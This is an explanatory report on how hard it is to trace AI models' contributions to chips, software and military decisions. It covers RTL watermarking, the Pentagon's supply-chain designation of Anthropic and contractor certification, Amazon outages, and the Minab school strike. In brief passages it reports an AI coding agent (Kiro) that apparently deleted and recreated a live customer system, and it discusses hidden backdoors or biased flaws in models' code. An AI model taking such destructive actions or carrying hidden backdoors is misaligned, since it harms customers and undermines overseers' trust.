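Siemens also offers design agents. Downing (2026) notes in *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* that all three companies' agents still rely on older design tools, and this makes some contributions very hard to see. Suppose an agent runs a synthesis program with many settings and keeps the netlist that uses the least power. The program produces every gate, but the agent chooses which version goes into the chip. A record of who wrote the RTL would not include that choice. To capture it, the chip company would have to save the agent's log and the settings it tried.

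### RTLMarker

Synthesis removes most of the clues in RTL, much as compilation removes them from software. *RTLMarker* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) presents a watermark for AI-written RTL that is meant to survive synthesis.

RTLMarker marks the code after a model has written it, using 15 rules that change the Verilog without changing what the circuit does, such as writing a number in a different base or swapping the two sides of a condition. One neural network chooses which rules to apply, and a second checks code for the mark. In one set of tests, about six rules on average could be applied to each design, and the first network used about four of them, because a design with fewer changes looks more natural.

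Most of these changes affect only the text. Whether an engineer writes a number as 165 or as A5, its form in hexadecimal (base 16), the synthesis program produces the same wires. To put a mark in the netlist, RTLMarker adds a small extra circuit. In the paper's example it works like this:

1. The design gets an additional input called a trigger, which is 0 in normal use.
2. When the trigger is 1, the circuit flips some of the eight bits of its output. The pattern 10100101, which is A5 in hexadecimal, determines which ones.
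3. The pattern holds encrypted information that identifies the model and the developer.
4. To read the mark, the detector follows the connections to the output in the netlist and recovers the pattern.

Wang and colleagues tested the mark on code from GPT-4 and two models specialised in chip design, using two standard sets of problems:

| Problem set | Marks found in RTL | Marks found in netlist |
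|---|---|---|
| RTLLM | 90–93% | 53–57% |
| VerilogEval | 88–91% | 19–26% |

The mark therefore survives synthesis in about half of the RTLLM designs and a quarter or fewer of the VerilogEval ones. Some of the VerilogEval designs are very simple circuits with little room for a mark. The RTL detector wrongly flagged up to 3.9% of unmarked designs. The netlist detector wrongly flagged none, but VerilogEval has only 156 problems and RTLLM has far fewer, so the tests are too small to rule out a false positive rate of 1%.

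Even before synthesis, methods designed for text and software did worse on this code. The plain green list detected 70–77% of the marked RTLLM designs, and SWEET 47–50%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to RTL leaving a model fewer choices than languages such as Python.

The netlist mark survives variable renaming but becomes harder to find, because the detector then has to check every signal of the right width. The trigger is a more serious weakness. An engineer who puts the marked block into a larger chip may connect the trigger permanently to 0. The synthesis program can then delete the extra gates because they have no effect, even if the engineer wasn't trying to remove a watermark. A security reviewer might also object to the trigger, since an undocumented input that corrupts a circuit's output looks like a backdoor.

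Wang and colleagues don't report how the mark affects the chip's area or speed. In their example, the overhead should be small. The pattern contains four 1s, so the circuit needs about four extra gates, one for each bit it can flip. That is negligible in a chip with millions of gates but could be a noticeable share of a very small circuit. The data also has to pass through an extra gate, which could slow the chip if that gate is on the slowest path.

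No one appears to have published a successor to RTLMarker for AI-written RTL, or a classifier that identifies which model wrote a piece of RTL. Researchers could build such a classifier with the methods they use for C and JavaScript.

### Marks in the layout

Other researchers add the mark after synthesis, so it doesn't have to survive that step. *Kerckhoffs-Compliant Watermarking for Physical Design IP Protection* (2026) describes PDMarks, which hides a mark in the layout. The layout program can place gates, build the clock network and run wires in many nearly equivalent ways, and a secret key determines some of these choices. "Kerckhoffs-compliant" means that the mark should stay secure even if an attacker knows the method, as long as the key is secret.

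The owner of a design can use the key to look for the mark in a suspect layout without changing the file. The paper reports stronger evidence of ownership than earlier marks, with little effect on the quality of the design. PDMarks identifies who owns a layout, but not which model helped create it. A design company could in principle use a separate key for each model, but it would have to know which model its engineers had used and apply the right key. The detector also needs the layout file, which buyers of finished chips don't normally get.

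### What a hardware bill of materials covers

Customers who want to know what is in a piece of equipment can ask for a hardware bill of materials (HBOM), the physical counterpart of an SBOM. CISA's *A Hardware Bill of Materials (HBOM) Framework for Supply Chain Risk Management* (2023) gives suppliers consistent names for component attributes, a format for describing different types of component, and advice on what to include depending on the HBOM's purpose.

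An HBOM describes physical parts and where they came from. For a car's control unit, it could list each chip and the company that made it. Software used to design a chip isn't a component, so the list wouldn't include a synthesis program or the model that operated it. An HBOM could therefore be complete and accurate without mentioning a model that had written all of a chip's RTL.

Even a chip's designer may not know everything AI contributed to it. Chip companies often license ready-made blocks, such as processor cores and memory controllers. The supplier may deliver a block as a netlist, a finished layout, or encrypted RTL that design software can process but engineers can't read. The chip company then has to rely on the supplier to disclose whether a model wrote the block.

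Reproducible builds help little with chip design, because repeating the path from RTL to layout requires the confidential RTL, the same versions of expensive closed tools and all the settings. Open-source design tools exist, and PDMarks works with one set of them, so an open chip project could let outsiders repeat these steps. But even a perfect match between two layout files doesn't prove that a particular chip came from that layout, because nobody can compute a hash of a piece of silicon.

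### Section 5949

The US government is preparing to enforce a rule on the origin of chips. Section 5949 of the defence act for the 2023 fiscal year bars federal agencies from buying products or services that contain chips from certain Chinese companies. Crowell & Moring's *Section 5949 Proposed Rule Puts the FAR Council's Chips on the Table* names the chip manufacturer SMIC and two makers of memory chips, ChangXin (CXMT) and Yangtze Memory (YMTC). The ban also covers their affiliates, and the government can add other companies.

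The council that writes the federal purchasing rules proposed the detailed rule on 17 February 2026 and took comments until 20 April, according to Inside Government Contracts' *FAR Council Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). The prohibition takes effect on 23 December 2027. The proposal includes a new contract clause for suppliers (Mayer Brown, 2026).

The proposed rule would apply to purchases of every size, including ordinary products sold in shops. But according to National Law Review, it generally wouldn't stop contractors from using the banned chips in their own business.

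The definition covers chips that the named companies "designed, produced, or provided", according to *FAR Council Proposes Rule to Ban Purchases of Certain Semiconductor Products*. So under Section 5949 it matters which company designed a chip, but not which tools that company used. If a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek wrote the RTL for a chip that a Taiwanese factory made for an American firm, using that model wouldn't bring the chip under the ban, as long as none of the listed companies took part.

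Complying will still take a lot of work, because one product can contain many chips from many suppliers, and some companies may have to redesign products to replace banned parts. But tracing a chip's maker is easier than tracing a model. Chips are ordered and shipped, so each company in the chain should have invoices and delivery records. Engineers also adapt a layout to a particular factory's manufacturing process, so a design company knows where its chips are made. A model may be used for a few minutes through a general subscription, or run on the design company's own computers, without any purchase record that links it to that chip.

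A supplier that lies about who made a chip is also easier to catch than one that lies about whether AI helped design it. A laboratory can open the package, look for the maker's markings and compare the circuit's structure with chips from known factories. It can't identify an AI model's contribution this way, because identical layouts produce the same chip whether an engineer or an AI agent placed the gates.

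## What a ban on a model covers, and whether a supplier can certify it

A laboratory can often tell which company made a chip, so a ban on a chipmaker can rest partly on physical evidence. In March 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tried to keep a model out of its supply chain by designating Anthropic a "supply chain risk". It told contractors to stop using Anthropic's products, including Claude, in defence work and to confirm in writing that they had stopped. According to *DoW’s Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026), a guide for contractors by the law firm Mayer Brown, no American company had received such a designation before.

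Contractors then had to work out what the ban covered. Some had built Claude into their products, some paid for it as a service, and some had only used it to write code they had already shipped.

### The dispute and the two designations

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the defence department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives both sides' reasons. The department objected to a supplier having a veto over military decisions. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, also wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter the model during an operation, and that a "black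 box" could contain hidden biases or backdoors. Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law didn't account for the surveillance AI makes possible. The government didn't rebut Anthropic's evidence that it can't access, change or shut down a model once the department has deployed it.

The talks broke down on 27 February. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Two formal designations followed, both dated 3 March. One relied on Section 3252 of the US laws on the armed forces, which lets the secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems. The other relied on Section 4713 of the laws on public contracts, which is part of the Federal Acquisition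 Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) and applies more broadly to purchases of information technology.

A few days later, the department's chief information officer issued a memo giving the department's offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. The offices and their contractors had the same period to confirm full compliance in writing. Only the chief information officer could grant an exemption, and only in "rare and extraordinary circumstances". The court dates the memo 5 March, while TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which four trade associations filed on Anthropic's side, dates it 6 March.

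The 180 days ended at the beginning of September. On 11 September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the department was still moving its own classified work to other models.

### Two courts, two results

Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the Section 3252 designation in March and ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the designation didn't fit the statute, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, and was arguing only that it couldn't trust the company.

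On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the Section 4713 designation by two votes to one. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that Section 4713 defines the risk in different words, including "manipulate" and "deny". The majority held that neither word implies a bad motive, so only Anthropic's conduct mattered. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she read the law as a defence against deliberate, deceptive subversion. The two courts interpreted different statutes, so their readings could both stand, but they disagreed about whether the government had violated the Constitution.

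CCIA, one of the four trade associations that supported Anthropic, warns that the ruling lets the department treat ordinary licence terms as a supply chain risk. CCIA has an interest in saying so, but the concern is reasonable. Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* (2026) points out that usage policies are common among AI companies. The department could therefore use the same reasoning against another developer. A supplier that had searched its products only for Claude would then have to search them again, unless it had recorded every model it used.

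On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words suggest a narrower purpose. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree. He based this prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The Section 4713 designation remains in force until the court acts.

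### What the Section 3252 designation covered

Section 3252 applies only to national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, military command or weapons. The department's purchasing rules extend it to information technology bought for inclusion in such a system, but not to equipment that a contractor acquires "incidental to a contract".

At a hearing on 24 March, the government's lawyer said the designation would not prohibit a contractor from using Claude Code under a general licence to write software for a national security system, according to an order issued two days later by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026). The lawyer also agreed that Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity had "absolutely no legal effect at all". Wiley adds that, on the government's account, the designation applied only where Anthropic was a formal subcontractor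 on the work. The department could still tell contractors not to use Claude as a tool, but only under some other authority.

On this reading, the Section 3252 designation restricted who could sell to the department, much as Section 5949 restricts whose chips agencies can buy. A contractor could comply by checking its list of subcontractors, without knowing who or what wrote the code.

The government's reading also fits most of the risk that Michael described. Anthropic might in theory refuse to let the department use a model in a certain way, but it can't block the use of code that Claude wrote last year and a contractor has already delivered. Hidden backdoors are a different risk, because a model with a hidden bias could pass it on through the code it writes, as CrowdStrike's tests of DeepSeek-R1 suggested. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models, so the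 risk of backdoors is no particular reason to remove Claude's code while keeping code from its competitors.

### What the Section 4713 designation covers

The government described the Section 4713 designation more broadly. According to TechNet, its lawyers told the D.C. Circuit that the designation bars the use of Anthropic's software in performing the department's contracts. A developer who uses Claude Code to write software under such a contract is using Anthropic's software to perform it. The designation therefore bans this use, which the government's lawyer said was allowed under Section 3252.

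The standard clause for enforcing this kind of ban is *Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act Orders* (2023), clause 52.204-30 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which sets the federal purchasing rules. A contractor may not "provide or use as part of the performance of the contract" any product or service from a banned source. The clause covers software and services with "embedded or incidental" information technology, and a source can be a supplier at any tier. Under its flow-down requirement, the contractor must put the same terms into all its subcontracts, even those for ordinary commercial products.

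The clause covers use as well as supply, so it can apply to work that leaves nothing in the product. Suppose an engineer writes a program by hand and asks Claude to look for security flaws. Claude finds none, and she delivers the program unchanged. She has used Claude in performing the contract, but nobody could tell this from the program.

National Law Review notes that the clause covers only use in performing the contract concerned, a narrower meaning of "use" than in Section 889, an earlier ban on certain Chinese telecommunications equipment. A defence contractor can therefore keep using Claude for its other customers. MeriTalk gave the same reading after the first court decisions in the spring.

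Whether the clause applies to Claude is less certain. The clause enforces "FASCSA orders", which it defines as orders to remove or exclude products or suppliers. Section 4713 is a separate power that lets an agency exclude a supplier from particular purchases or classes of purchases. Wiley wrote in the spring that the government had issued no exclusion order against Anthropic. The trade associations argued that the department was using Section 4713 to get the effect of such an order without the required procedure. Even a valid order doesn't automatically apply to an older contract. If the government issues the order after inviting bids, it has to add it to the invitation or the contract. A contractor therefore has to check each contract for the clause and for any later change that mentions Anthropic.

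### Both readings applied to Bun

Bun, the JavaScript runtime that Claude largely rewrote in Rust, adds a complication because Anthropic owns it. The table shows how the two designations would probably apply to Bun and some related cases. Its entries are inferences from the rules and the government's statements, since the courts didn't decide these cases.

| What the contractor does | Section 3252, as the government's lawyers explained it | Section 4713, if clause 52.204-30 applies |
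|---|---|---|
| Writes defence software with Claude Code under a general licence | Allowed | Banned |
| Supplies an invoicing program compiled with Bun 1.4 | Allowed | Probably banned |
| Supplies a weapons program compiled with Bun 1.4 | Probably allowed if Anthropic isn't a subcontractor | Probably banned |
| Supplies a program containing another project's library, partly written by Claude | Probably allowed | Unclear |
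| Uses Claude only for commercial customers | Allowed | Allowed |

An invoicing program falls outside Section 3252 because the definition of a national security system excludes routine business applications, such as payroll and finance, unless they're classified. A weapons program falls within the definition, but downloading Bun for free doesn't make Anthropic a subcontractor, and it's doubtful that Bun counts as something "purchased" for the system.

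Under the clause, the main question is who produced or provided Bun. Any release Anthropic's staff have published since the company bought Bun is an Anthropic product, whether it contains the old Zig code or Claude's Rust, and it would be one even if people had written every line. A contractor can learn from a good SBOM whether a program contains Bun, without any record of who wrote Bun's code.

Suppose volunteers copy Bun's Rust code, rename the project and publish their own version. Claude still wrote most of the code, but Anthropic no longer provides the product. If the clause covers only what Anthropic provides, a contractor could switch to the copy and keep nearly identical code. If it also covers whatever Claude wrote, it covers every library with a few functions Claude wrote, including libraries whose users have never had an Anthropic account. Small developers told the California court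 that they didn't know whether they could keep using such open-source libraries.

On the narrower reading, the ban covers Anthropic's products and the use of Claude during a defence contract, but not code that Claude wrote earlier for someone else. This reading fits the clause's wording better, since the volunteers produce and provide the copied version. It is also the only one suppliers could follow with any confidence.

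### What the trade associations told the court

In a brief filed with the D.C. Circuit on 22 April, TechNet and the three other associations wrote that contractors often can't readily determine whether a line of code or a component "originated with Claude's assistance". Their members use Claude to write code at every level of their products, and the associations say nobody can cleanly extract this code afterwards. Some members also use Claude to test security, including for certificates the government requires, and to find and repair vulnerabilities. They therefore argue that a contractor must ask whether Claude was involved in anything the contractor does to perform the contract, not just whether it sold Claude to the department.

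The department had given itself 180 days, but the associations' members reported that contracting officers wanted them to start complying within days or weeks. The associations said replacing Claude in some products would take at least six months of development. They also listed questions they said nobody had answered, such as whether the ban on commercial activity covered code written by Claude in products already shipping to commercial customers. A month earlier, the government's lawyer had said that this ban had no legal effect, but had declined to agree to a court order against it because the department was "continuing to assess the situation".

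The four associations had a clear interest in the case. Their members sell technology to the government, many of those members use Claude, and one association also represents AI developers. All four wanted the court to cancel the designation, and a ban is easier to challenge if it looks impossible to follow. They gave no figures on how often contractors fail to identify Claude's code, and named no contractor that had tried to identify it.

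Even so, the claim about old code is believable, because few of the agents' pull requests at the startup Bashi AI carried a marker. A large contractor with years of code and many suppliers is unlikely to do better unless it planned for this. The claim is weaker for current work, because even if a contractor can't say who wrote a function in 2025, it can find out which teams pay for Claude now and tell them to stop.

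### Reasonable inquiry and the three-day report

Clause 52.204-30 requires a contractor to make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether its work includes banned products, which means searching the relevant information it already has. The contractor doesn't have to prove that its work is free of them, carry out an internal audit or pay for an outside one. According to National Law Review, a company that submits an offer represents that it has made a reasonable inquiry and doesn't propose to provide or use anything banned.

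If the ban covers Claude, this inquiry might include invoices, lists of software accounts, commit labels and any session logs the company has kept. A contractor that found 12 Claude subscriptions in its accounts would have to ask what the subscribers had used them for. It wouldn't have to run an attribution classifier over its whole codebase. The results would be a poor basis for a certification, because classifiers are often wrong when a model's code is rare.

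This standard requires companies to use the information they have but not to collect more, so a company that keeps poor records can end up with less to report. Suppose developers at two contractors used Claude equally often on a defence program. One contractor saved a contribution record for every change and can list 300 files that contain Claude's work. The other kept no logs and let developers commit everything under their own names, so a search of its files finds nothing to report. Its developers may still remember using Claude, and an honest inquiry would include asking them, but memories fade and people leave.

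The clause also has a timetable for checking and reporting:

1. At least once every three months, the contractor checks a government website, SAM.gov, for new orders.
2. If a new order could affect its supply chain, it makes a reasonable inquiry.
3. If it finds that it has supplied or used a banned product, or hears this from a subcontractor at any tier, it reports this within three business days.
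4. Within another ten business days, it describes what it had done to prevent the use and what more it will do.

A contractor that learns on a Thursday that a distant supplier used Claude must therefore report it by the following Tuesday. This is feasible because the report needs only basic facts, such as the contract number, the product, the vendor, the brand and the manufacturer's part number. These details suit a network router much better than code. Forty lines of generated code have no part number, and the report has no place for the file, the commit or the model version. The department could therefore learn that a supplier had used Claude without learning where the generated code ended up.

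### The certification forms of July 2026

In the summer the department began to enforce the ban, and contractors received requests for non-use certifications. These are written statements that they don't use Anthropic's products in their contract work. Mayer Brown reported on 15 July that the requests differed in deadlines, scope and wording between agencies and between offices of the same agency. Some contractors received them even though their contracts didn't contain the relevant clauses.

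The simplest forms asked a contractor to tick a box saying that it "does" or "does not" use Anthropic's products to perform a contract. Mayer Brown had seen one worded so badly that a contractor could arguably tick either box. Even a clearly written form can leave a gap if it asks only about present use. A company that stopped using Claude in June could truthfully tick "does not" in July and still deliver code that Claude wrote in May.

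Main contractors often sent their suppliers longer questionnaires, which asked whether the supplier used Anthropic's products or models, whether anything it delivered relied on them, whether its own suppliers used them, whether it planned to use them, and how quickly it could remove them. Some main contractors wrote their own certification instead of passing on the government's text. A supplier to several main contractors could receive several different forms in one week.

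One main contractor's form gave suppliers two choices. They could certify a "verified absence" of Anthropic's products after a comprehensive audit of their own systems and their suppliers, or admit to using the products and commit to removing them by a fixed date. The clause explicitly doesn't require an audit, so the contractor was demanding more than the clause does. A supplier that had made only a reasonable inquiry and found nothing couldn't truthfully choose either option.

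Choosing the wrong answer could create legal risk. Many of the questionnaires ended with a certification of accuracy that cited the False Statements Act, which makes it a crime to lie to the federal government about something that matters to its decisions. A person must act knowingly and wilfully to commit the offence, so an honest mistake about one old function shouldn't qualify. But a manager who certifies that the company did a comprehensive audit when it didn't has made a false statement about the audit, even if the company's code contains nothing from Claude.

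Mayer Brown advises contractors to certify only what they have checked. A careful answer identifies the contract and clause, says which Anthropic products the company looked for and where, and states any assumptions. It also distinguishes between use in the contract work itself, in business systems that support it, and in unrelated commercial work. This is good advice for contractors, but it makes their answers harder for the department to use. If 500 suppliers each define the scope of their own search, the department can't learn how much of its software involves Claude by counting their answers.

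Each extra supplier also makes it less likely that all the certifications are correct. If a main contractor collects 40 certifications and each has a 95% chance of being correct, the chance that all of them are is 0.95 to the power of 40, or about 13%. At 99% each, it is about 67%. This assumes that the suppliers' mistakes are independent. If many suppliers rely on the same tool and its maker has added Claude without telling them, all of their certifications will be wrong.

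### DeepSeek, High Flyer and GSA's draft clause

Congress has also banned models by naming their developers. Section 1532 of the defence act for the 2026 fiscal year is meant to exclude from defence work AI made by the Chinese company DeepSeek or by High Flyer, the investment firm behind it. Unlike the ban on Claude, this ban doesn't depend on whether the defence secretary exceeded his powers, because Congress chose the companies itself.

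Section 1532 is harder to verify. Claude is a closed model, available outside government systems only through Anthropic or companies that work with it, so a contractor that uses it normally has an account and often an invoice. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so an engineer can run one on her own computer without an account, and a hosting company can offer one under its own brand. A developer can also train one further and release the result under a new name, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5. A contractor could therefore find no payments to DeepSeek in its accounts and still have code written by a DeepSeek model in its product.

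The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs shared purchasing contracts for federal agencies, has taken another approach in its draft AI clause. The March 2026 version would have required suppliers to disclose all the AI they used. Read literally, that could include line completion in a code editor and an email spam filter. The June version exempts embedded and incidental use, which would make it much easier to follow, but suppliers would have to decide whether a coding agent is incidental. A contractor selling a payroll program could argue that the government is buying the program and that the agent was only a tool for making it. On that reading, the contractor could comply without disclosing the model that wrote most of the program.

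These rules treat incidental technology in opposite ways. Clause 52.204-30 expressly covers embedded and incidental technology, GSA's June draft exempts it, and the rules for Section 3252 leave out equipment that a contractor acquires incidentally. A company that sells the same program to a civilian agency and to the Department of Defense could therefore have to investigate its use of Claude for one customer but not the other. GSA restored Anthropic's products to its own purchasing schemes on 3 April, after the first California ruling, so the company could legally sell a civilian agency a program with Claude built in and still need a version without it for the military.

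### Which bans a supplier can verify

Of the things a ban might cover, a supplier can most reliably check whether a product runs the banned model. A product that does so must either contain the model's weights or send requests to a server that runs it. Engineers can inspect the product's files, settings and network traffic, and the customer can repeat many of these checks. If the requests go to another company's service, the supplier also has to find out which model that company uses, because an older model may be offered under a new name. Even then, the supplier is checking what the product uses now, and can check again after each update.

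A ban on buying or using a service is harder to check but still manageable. The supplier can cancel its accounts, block the service on the computers it uses for a contract, and send permitted requests through a gateway that logs them. It could then certify that it has held no Anthropic accounts for the contract since a certain date and has blocked access on those computers. That statement is specific enough for an auditor to test. But it wouldn't rule out an engineer using a chatbot on her own phone, and it would depend on other vendors disclosing which models their tools use, so the supplier couldn't use these checks to show that no one used Claude.

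Past help with code is different, because a supplier can almost never prove that it didn't happen. One commit label or saved session may be enough to show that Claude worked on a file, but finding neither proves little, because labels and logs are so often missing. The supplier can honestly certify only what it searched and what it found, for example that it checked the commit messages and surviving logs of four named repositories from January 2025 onwards and found no mention of Claude. The department could verify that search, but it could not confirm that none of the code came from Claude.

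If a government needs to exclude a model's contributions as well as the model, it would do better to apply the rule to future work. It could require contribution records from the first day of a contract, accept older code after ordinary security tests, and say whether open-source libraries count. The records would still have gaps, but suppliers would know from the start what to save. But with Claude, the department announced the ban first, and contractors began to look for evidence of what they had used only afterwards.

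## Who answers when the trail is incomplete

People also look for evidence after software fails. They may want to find the cause, check what else the same model wrote, or decide who should pay for the damage. Engineers can often find the cause without knowing what wrote the code, but finding the model's other work requires some record of where people used the model. In a legal claim, the need for tracing depends on who is suing whom.

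### Finding the cause

Suppose a payroll program starts to miscalculate overtime, and its developers know that it worked 1,000 commits ago. They test the version halfway between then and now. The result shows which half contains the commit that introduced the fault, so each test halves the number of suspect commits. After about ten tests only one is left, and the developers can read it and fix the fault. Git has a command for this search, called bisect. It needs a saved history and a test that makes the fault appear, but it works regardless of who or what wrote the commits.

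A record of the model's part is more useful for finding out why the mistake happened. A saved prompt could show whether the developer asked for the wrong overtime rule or the model implemented the right one incorrectly. The company would correct its instructions in the first case, and add tests or change models in the second.

Two disputes over outages at Amazon show how hard it can be to establish this from outside. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, had caused a 13-hour interruption at AWS, its cloud business, in December 2025. The Decoder's summary of the article says the agent had decided to delete and recreate a system that customers used. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, the newspaper relied on four unnamed people, and AWS never released its internal report on the cause.

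Amazon confirms the disruption but says it affected a single service in one of 39 regions and was caused by misconfigured access controls, "not AI". It says the same problem could have occurred with any other tool or with a person working by hand. Amazon doesn't say whether Kiro made the change. The two accounts are partly compatible, because the Financial Times also reported that the agent had its operator's permissions and that the engineers needed no second approval. An agent could have made a destructive change that proper access controls would have blocked. Amazon has since required a second person to review access to its live systems, which works whichever model an engineer uses.

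The newspaper also reported a second AWS outage, which Amazon says never happened. The OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, reports at least two outages and classifies them as an AI incident. The entry's summary is AI-generated, so it adds little to the press reports.

The other dispute concerns Amazon's shopping site, which had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026. During one of them, shoppers couldn't check out or see prices for about six hours. Amazon blamed "a software code deployment" at the time, according to Fortune (2026). *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the Financial Times saw two versions of a document for a meeting about the outages. The earlier version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents going back months, and someone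 deleted this before the meeting. CNBC obtained documents in which the executive in charge wrote that the company hadn't fully established safeguards for using generative AI.

Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. But Amazon calls the cause "unrelated to AI", because its systems should have limited the effects of the engineer's mistake.

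This is the best-confirmed link between AI and any of these outages, because Amazon acknowledges it. Yet a line-by-line contribution record would probably not have shown it. If the engineer typed the change, the record would correctly list a human author, and only the saved conversation or the engineer's own account would reveal the advice. A correct wiki page, a better answer from the tool, a more sceptical engineer or a stronger safeguard might each have prevented the outage, so what counts as the cause is also partly a matter of choice. The public evidence doesn't confirm that AI-written code caused any of the incidents.

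### Recalling a model's other work

Suppose researchers discover that a coding model often writes code that creates password-reset links with an ordinary random number generator, whose output an attacker can predict. A company that used the model wants to find every file with this fault. It can search its records for files the model contributed to, or search all its code for the faulty pattern.

Say the company has 10,000 source files. The model worked on 400 of them and put the fault in 40. Another 20 files have the same fault because people or other models made the same mistake. The company's records name the model for 35% of the files it worked on, the rate at which agents' pull requests had markers at the startup Bashi AI. A scanning program recognises 90% of the faulty files and wrongly flags 1% of the others, such as a game that uses the ordinary generator harmlessly. Engineers then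 read every file that either search returns:

| Search | Files to read | Faulty files found, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Records that cover 35% of the model's files | 140 | 14 |
| Complete records | 400 | 40 |
| Pattern the scanner usually recognises (90%) | 153 | 54 |
| Pattern the scanner rarely recognises (10%) | 105 | 6 |

The figures assume that the gaps in the records are unrelated to which files are faulty, and that engineers always notice the fault when they read a file. For an easily recognised fault, the scanner does better than even complete records, because it also finds the 20 faulty files the model never touched. Checking the partial records as well would mean reading about 126 more files to find one or two more faults.

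The partial records are more useful than the scanner when the fault is hard to recognise. If the model tends to omit the check for whether a reset link has expired, there may be no telltale text to search for, and the missing check could belong in any of several places. In this case, the company finds more than twice as many faulty files with the partial records as with the scanner. Records are even more valuable when nobody knows what the fault is. If researchers learn that an attacker tampered with a model's training but not what the model then inserted, the company has no pattern to search for and can only review the files that the model may have written.

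Searching by model can fail even when every file has a record, if the records omit the model's version or lineage. Without lineage records, a search for Kimi K2.5 would miss code by its descendant Composer 2. Less precise evidence can still narrow the search. If invoices show that one team used the model between March and May, the company can start with that team's commits from those months.

A pattern search needs code that the company can read, so it may miss faults in a supplier's compiled component. It also works poorly when a model's flaws take many forms. In CrowdStrike's tests of DeepSeek-R1, for example, sensitive words in the prompt made various kinds of flaws more common, so saved prompts would help more than a list of suspicious code. After finding the faulty files by either method, the company still has to work out which releases contain them and who received those releases, and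 an SBOM can help with that.

### The Minab school strike

When a model helps with a decision, there may be no code to search. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two cruise missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and reported 157 deaths, including 123 children, though other counts differ. The US government hadn't publicly accepted responsibility by late September, and the Pentagon hadn't published its investigation by 23 October.

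The US military's use of AI to choose targets in the campaign is also well established. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior US officials who said the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify priority targets. Maven is a Palantir platform that combines intelligence from many sources.

AI's role in this strike is known only from press reports, mostly based on unnamed officials. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that drew on people involved in the Pentagon's review. They said that US records still listed the site as a military facility, that staff entered it into Maven with other candidates, and that Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Some staff trusted Maven too much and expected it to flag outdated records. Palantir says that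 it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

Reports disagree about Claude's role. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) reports that Maven uses Claude and other AI tools to generate and rank targets. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that Claude helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers but doesn't directly create targets. They thought human error was a more likely cause than new technology.

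Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that the company had no access to these uses and didn't know exactly how the military used its models. He still believed the military had followed the principle that "a human makes the final decision". The Next Web objects that he couldn't know this without knowing how the model was used, which is a fair criticism. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he also believed a person had made the decision, but this too was only his own assessment.

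The cause is clearer than Claude's role. Several reports point to outdated intelligence, which people could discover without knowing which model ran in Maven. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a 2019 note in which an analyst recorded changes at the site. The analyst's software wasn't linked to the database used to develop targets, so the warning never reached the commanders. Similarly, a supplier may hold contribution records that its customers never see.

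According to Torpey, Palantir later added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for reasons to reject it. This resembles searching code for a faulty pattern, because it can catch outdated information no matter which system or person recommended the target.

### What a log of a decision could show

A detailed log could settle several points that the press reports leave open. It would have to include what went into the system, what came out, and what people did next:

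| What the log contains | What investigators could learn about Minab | What they still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Model, prompt and source data | Whether Claude processed this site, and how old the data was | Whether the officers realised how old it was |
| Output | Whether the system recommended the site, and how highly it ranked it | How much weight anyone gave the ranking |
| Warnings and responses | Whether a warning about old data appeared, and who dismissed it | Why that person dismissed it |
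| Checks and approvals | Who vetted and approved the target, and when | How carefully they considered it |

The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three people who told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform included alerts to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored the alerts for "expediency". Bloomberg's sources couldn't explain why some staff expected Maven to flag old records. The two accounts may describe different software. A log could show whether an alert appeared for this site and who saw it.

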